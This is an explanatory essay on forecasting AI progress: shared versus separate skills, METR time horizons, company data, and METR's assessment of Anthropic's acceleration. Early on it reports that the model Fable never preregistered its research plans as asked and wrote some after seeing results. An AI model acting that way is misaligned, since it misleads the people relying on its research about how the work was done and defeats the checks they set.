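Fable also did well on a task further from programming. When Mollick asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before the business opened, so he did not learn whether Fable could run it.

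In a third test, Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was joyless, and the second had turned into a children's game. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, Fable wrote a confident answer that didn't take into account what Auden had said about it. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

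Fable's original research had a similar weakness. It chose a question about the cost of registering a company, found the data and wrote a paper. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, and when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50, they fell by about 17%. Other records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to register its plans publicly in advance, but it never did, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

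These are one expert's impressions of a handful of projects, with no comparison group, and nobody has fully checked the research. They still add some evidence to the benchmark results. Fable's abilities in programming, research and analysis carried over to subjects as different as municipal contracts and modern poetry, and so did its failures. In both the course and the paper, it did the difficult work well but then failed to judge whether the result was good. METR found a similar weakness when models designed evaluations and scored arguments.

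The next model may not always narrow such gaps. In December, Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but had regressed in many forms of usefulness, and he continued to use Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. If he is right, a law firm that upgraded because of higher reasoning scores could get a worse assistant.

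## What each view implies for the pace of AI progress

The shared-ability and separate-skills views can imply the same timeline for a typical skill but different paces of change. Suppose AI developers need between 1 and 10 years to bring each of ten skills to a professional standard, and every length of time in that range is equally likely. Under both views, a skill takes 5.5 years on average.

In the separate-skills view, the ten times are independent. Ten random points divide the nine-year range into eleven gaps that average about 0.8 years each, so on average the first skill arrives after about 1.8 years and the last after about 9.2. In the shared-ability view, all ten skills take the same length of time, so they arrive together, after 5.5 years on average.

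| | Ten independent times | One shared time |
|---|---|---|
| First skill, on average | 1.8 years | 5.5 years |
| Last skill, on average | 9.2 years | 5.5 years |
| Chance of at least one skill within 2 years | 69% | 11% |
| Chance of all ten within 5.5 years | 0.1% | 50% |

The expected number of finished skills at any date is the same in both columns, and after 5.5 years it is five. With independent times the actual number will probably be close to five, but with a shared time it will be either none or all ten. If the skills are separate, the first is therefore finished earlier and the last later, with a more gradual change in between. A company that sells a tool for one skill would benefit from the early start. An employer who wants to automate a job that needs all ten would wait about two-thirds longer than in the shared-ability view.

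The views also differ on what an early success implies. If the first skill arrives after two years, the other nine should follow immediately under the shared-ability view. Under the separate-skills view, each of the nine could still arrive at any time between year 2 and year 10, so the average wait is another four years.

Real skills probably fall in between. If each skill's arrival time is the average of one draw shared by all the skills and one draw of its own, the first skill arrives after about 3.7 years and the last after about 7.3.

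### Forecasting field by field or from one index

Someone who thinks skills are separate has to forecast each one and then combine the forecasts. Hanson did this informally in the years before large language models by asking AI researchers with long experience how far their own specialty had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, and most had seen no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

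Hanson's method assumes that each specialty will keep advancing at its past speed. That assumption failed when models trained on general text overtook specialised programs in many language tasks at once, because the advance came from outside those specialties. But forecasting field by field avoids assuming that success in one field will spread to others. That second assumption can easily fail too, as a chart in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from May 2025, shows. Someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 could have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

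The alternative is to extend the trend of a single index, such as METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold in METR's original estimate. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but still takes the current rate as a sign that about three years remain until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

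*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, describes a more careful version of the method. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' horizons, then extends the line to a working day (8 hours), week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours). It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with randomly chosen sets of models. This accounts for variation between models but not for the possibility that METR's tasks are unrepresentative. The paper calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast that AI will replace products.

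In spring 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which is about seven doublings. If horizons double every four months, models would reach a horizon of one working year in 28 months, around August 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in 2030.

This gives a date for software tasks that a program can score. Getting a date for legal work or management requires also assuming that those skills improve at the same pace, as the shared-ability view does. Second Thoughts complained that readers of METR's first study had overlooked this assumption and taken the trend as evidence that AI would replace most office workers within five years.

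### Whether every doubling is equally hard

Even within software, the extrapolation treats each doubling of task length as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of the curve, requiring only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

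The line was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took much more improvement.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their version by predicting results on tasks they had left out of the calculation. Its average predictions were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for older systems, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the flat stretch does little to undermine the recent trend. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

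Nguyen and Fithian's findings are more of a problem for predicting the next seven doublings. METR's tasks take people up to about 30 hours, and nobody has measured how AI difficulty changes with task length beyond that. The line relating the two could flatten again, in which case models would move quickly from week-long to month-long tasks, or it could steepen. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect it to stay straight.

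In research on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, human working time was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed. For such work, a forecaster who knows that a job takes a person a week still knows little about when AI will be able to do it.

### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares extrapolations of this kind with records of how AI performs inside the companies that build it. The extrapolations he criticises start with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and assume that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points, so a model that gains 15 points should manage tasks eight times as long. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index in this way to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

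Small errors in the conversion have large effects. A 30-point gain implies a 64-fold increase in task length if task length doubles every five points, but a 32-fold increase if it doubles every six.

The company data give far shorter times. Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The extrapolated horizons are about nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, which is 41 times Google's.

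METR's use of newcomers' working times could explain up to a tenfold difference, which would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, they would close these gaps in seven or eight months, and the full 33-fold gap in about 20 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon make up for differences in level.

His more serious claim is that reliable performance on real work is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations imply. OpenAI's own figures for March and October only roughly support him. Extending a curve through them suggests that the 80% horizon doubles about every 20 months, while the 50% horizon doubles every five. At those rates, agents at OpenAI would reach a 50% success rate on eight-hour tasks within about nine months, but would not reach 80% for around eight years.

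The 80% figures are too uncertain to treat eight years as a forecast. But the calculation does show that the date when AI becomes useful depends heavily on the required success rate, which a single index doesn't show. A researcher who can discard failed attempts should expect useful AI much earlier than a hospital that can't.

Forecasters can reply that they anticipated part of this gap. Naam says *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that tasks in real workplaces might be much harder than METR's. But he also finds that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those in the company data, a difference too large for newcomers' working times to explain.

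Naam's data also come only from AI research, not the whole economy. In AI research, models have received enormous investment and their users are experts. If trends on programming benchmarks overstate reliability even there, they are unlikely to predict it better in fields that developers have neglected.

### From better coding to faster progress everywhere

Progress in programming could matter for every other skill even if programming practice improved none of them directly. Programming is a large part of AI research, and AI research produces better models. The argument depends on four claims:

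1. AI makes programmers at AI companies much more productive.
2. More productive programming speeds up AI research as a whole.
3. Faster research makes models improve faster.
4. That improvement reaches skills far from programming.

The evidence for a large gain in programming is good, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's programs as they had in 2021–2024. It cautioned that this figure overstates the gain in productivity.

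How much more research that allows depends on the rest of the job. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 90 days of a 100-day project a hundredfold, those 90 days shrink to 0.9. The other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days, an overall speed-up of about ninefold. Making the 90 days of work instantaneous would raise the speed-up only to tenfold. Extending the hundredfold gain to 99 of the 100 days would raise it to about fiftyfold.

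The pace of progress therefore depends more on the remaining work than on further gains in the work AI already does well. In the shared-ability view, a model that becomes much better at programming also becomes better at choosing experiments and judging their results, so the remaining work speeds up too. In the separate-skills view, that work could stay slow for years. METR's recent tests, in which models were weak at designing evaluations and judging arguments, suggest that some of it does depend on separate skills. Some delays don't depend on skill, such as waiting for an experiment to finish on a limited number of chips.

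The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of work. When code takes less effort to produce, researchers may use more of it. For example, they could try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, uses Anthropic's eightfold figure to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and that each project needs a fixed amount of each. Even if coding took no time, they could complete only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that either researchers now use more code in place of other work, coding used to fill at least seven eighths of their time, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old code.

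If the new code is as good as the old, as Kwa assumes, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. He notes that others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's note described using the extra code to test more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before, which would mean that much of that code produces little.

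AI could greatly accelerate research before it can automate the whole job. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. The formula supports the criticism, since speeding up 90% of the work produces a ninefold gain even while people still do the rest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to measure whether its models were improving faster and how much of any change came from AI. METR, which took no payment, interviewed about 15 people and saw scores for unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

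According to passages of METR's report quoted by Mowshowitz, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

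The margin of error leaves out some sources of uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

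Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, a number METR stresses is very uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the earlier one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would still have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR reached this figure partly because it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Naam also attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models to the company catching up with its competitors.

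Staff reported much larger gains in informal polls. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, overall productivity could have only doubled, because the bottleneck formula gives that result when 55% of the work speeds up twelvefold and the rest doesn't speed up at all.

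Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as arguing that publishing the causes of the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In late November, a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. In its reply (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusions but refuses to give the committee the full text.

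The redactions make METR's judgement harder to rely on, though they aren't evidence that METR exaggerated. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had also compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, so it had a commercial reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress, but the finding also added to the pressure for regulation.

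The assessment is reasonable evidence that faster research is making at least one company's models improve faster, but much weaker evidence that the improvement extends to other skills. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. A company could double its pace on those tasks while its models improved no faster than before at negotiating contracts or running a project.

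It is also unclear whether the acceleration will continue. If AI doubles the pace of research but each new improvement takes twice as much research as the last, models would go back to improving at the old rate. METR saw no sign of such strongly diminishing returns, and no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its final view.

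### How separate skills could still arrive quickly

AI could progress quickly even if skills are separate, because developers can work on many skills at the same time and AI can help them with each one.

Harvey's legal model gives a rough idea of how much compute it takes to train a model for one field. Harvey trained it for two months on about 150 chips. If a thousand other fields each needed the same, a developer could train for all of them at once in two months with 150,000 chips. Companies already use numbers of chips in that range to pretrain a single large model.

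Chips are only part of the cost, since Harvey also built about 1,750 practice tasks with detailed grading lists. At that rate, a thousand fields would need about 1.75 million tasks. Much of the work of building them is writing and programming, which language models can increasingly do.

Lower training costs would also change which skills developers neglect. Suppose a skill would earn a developer $1 million but cost $5 million to train. The developer would have no financial reason to train it, so in the separate-skills view it would hardly improve. If AI cut the cost to $500,000, training would become worthwhile. A forecaster who extrapolated from years of flat performance would miss the change.

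The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to take the form of many services, each built for a limited range of tasks. If someone needed a skill that no existing system had, they could ask for it, and services that specialized in development would build a new service to provide it. Together, the services could do almost anything, although no single one would have general ability. Drexler agreed with Hanson that broad competence would come from many parts, but he expected AI to take over the work of making them.

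Suppose one of the ten skills in the example is the ability to train AI systems, and that once AI has it, work on the remaining skills goes twice as fast. If this ability comes first, after 1.8 years, the remaining 7.4 years of work take 3.7. The last skill then arrives after 5.5 years, the same as under the shared-ability view. If the training ability is equally likely to come at any point in the order, the last skill arrives after about 7.3 years on average.

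One weakness of Drexler's picture is that many jobs are hard to divide among separate services. Somebody has to split up the work, notice when the parts don't fit together and decide whether the result is good, and recent models do similar work badly. Another weakness is that building practice tasks for a new field requires knowing what good work in that field looks like. If an AI writes the grading list for a legal letter and leaves out the thing an experienced lawyer would check first, the model that trains on it will learn to leave it out too.

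Some skills also depend on feedback that more computing can't speed up. If a model designs a treatment for a slow disease, it may take years to find out whether the treatment worked. Robots have a similar problem when simulators are not accurate enough, and Lee makes this argument about hammering a nail. Progress on these skills could remain slow even with a large budget and excellent AI researchers.

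From outside, fast progress of this kind would look like progress driven by one shared ability, but it would be easier to interrupt. If developers ran short of money, or a law limited how much they could train, the skills they dropped would stop improving. If all skills depended on one underlying ability, the dropped skills would keep improving as long as developers improved any skill.

### Where current forecasters stand

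How fast people expect AI to progress often depends on which of the four claims they accept. Mowshowitz accepts all four, and he thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. He allows that unexpected bottlenecks could delay it, and he fears it would probably end in human extinction.

Todd also expects AI to take over research soon. Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal figures, he estimates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His estimate doesn't cover how quickly other work would follow. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

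Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate is well above that range, although its lowest plausible value, 1.3, is at the top of it. Imas and Garicano question how much of the faster progress comes from AI. If they are right, the pace depends more on spending and could slow when spending does.

McCandlish is more cautious about the numbers than many outside observers. He says AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

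Lee doubts the last claim because he thinks most office work is too hard to simulate for training. Naam objects to an earlier step in the argument, because he thinks benchmarks overstate what AI can do even in the research that is supposed to drive everything else.

Naam and Mowshowitz reach opposite conclusions about *AI 2027*. Naam finds that the scenario overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks AI can complete. Mowshowitz thinks METR's assessment puts the world several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Both could be right, because Naam is measuring what agents finish reliably on their own, and METR was told that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers. A company can double its pace with agents that often fail if its staff can tell which attempts to keep.
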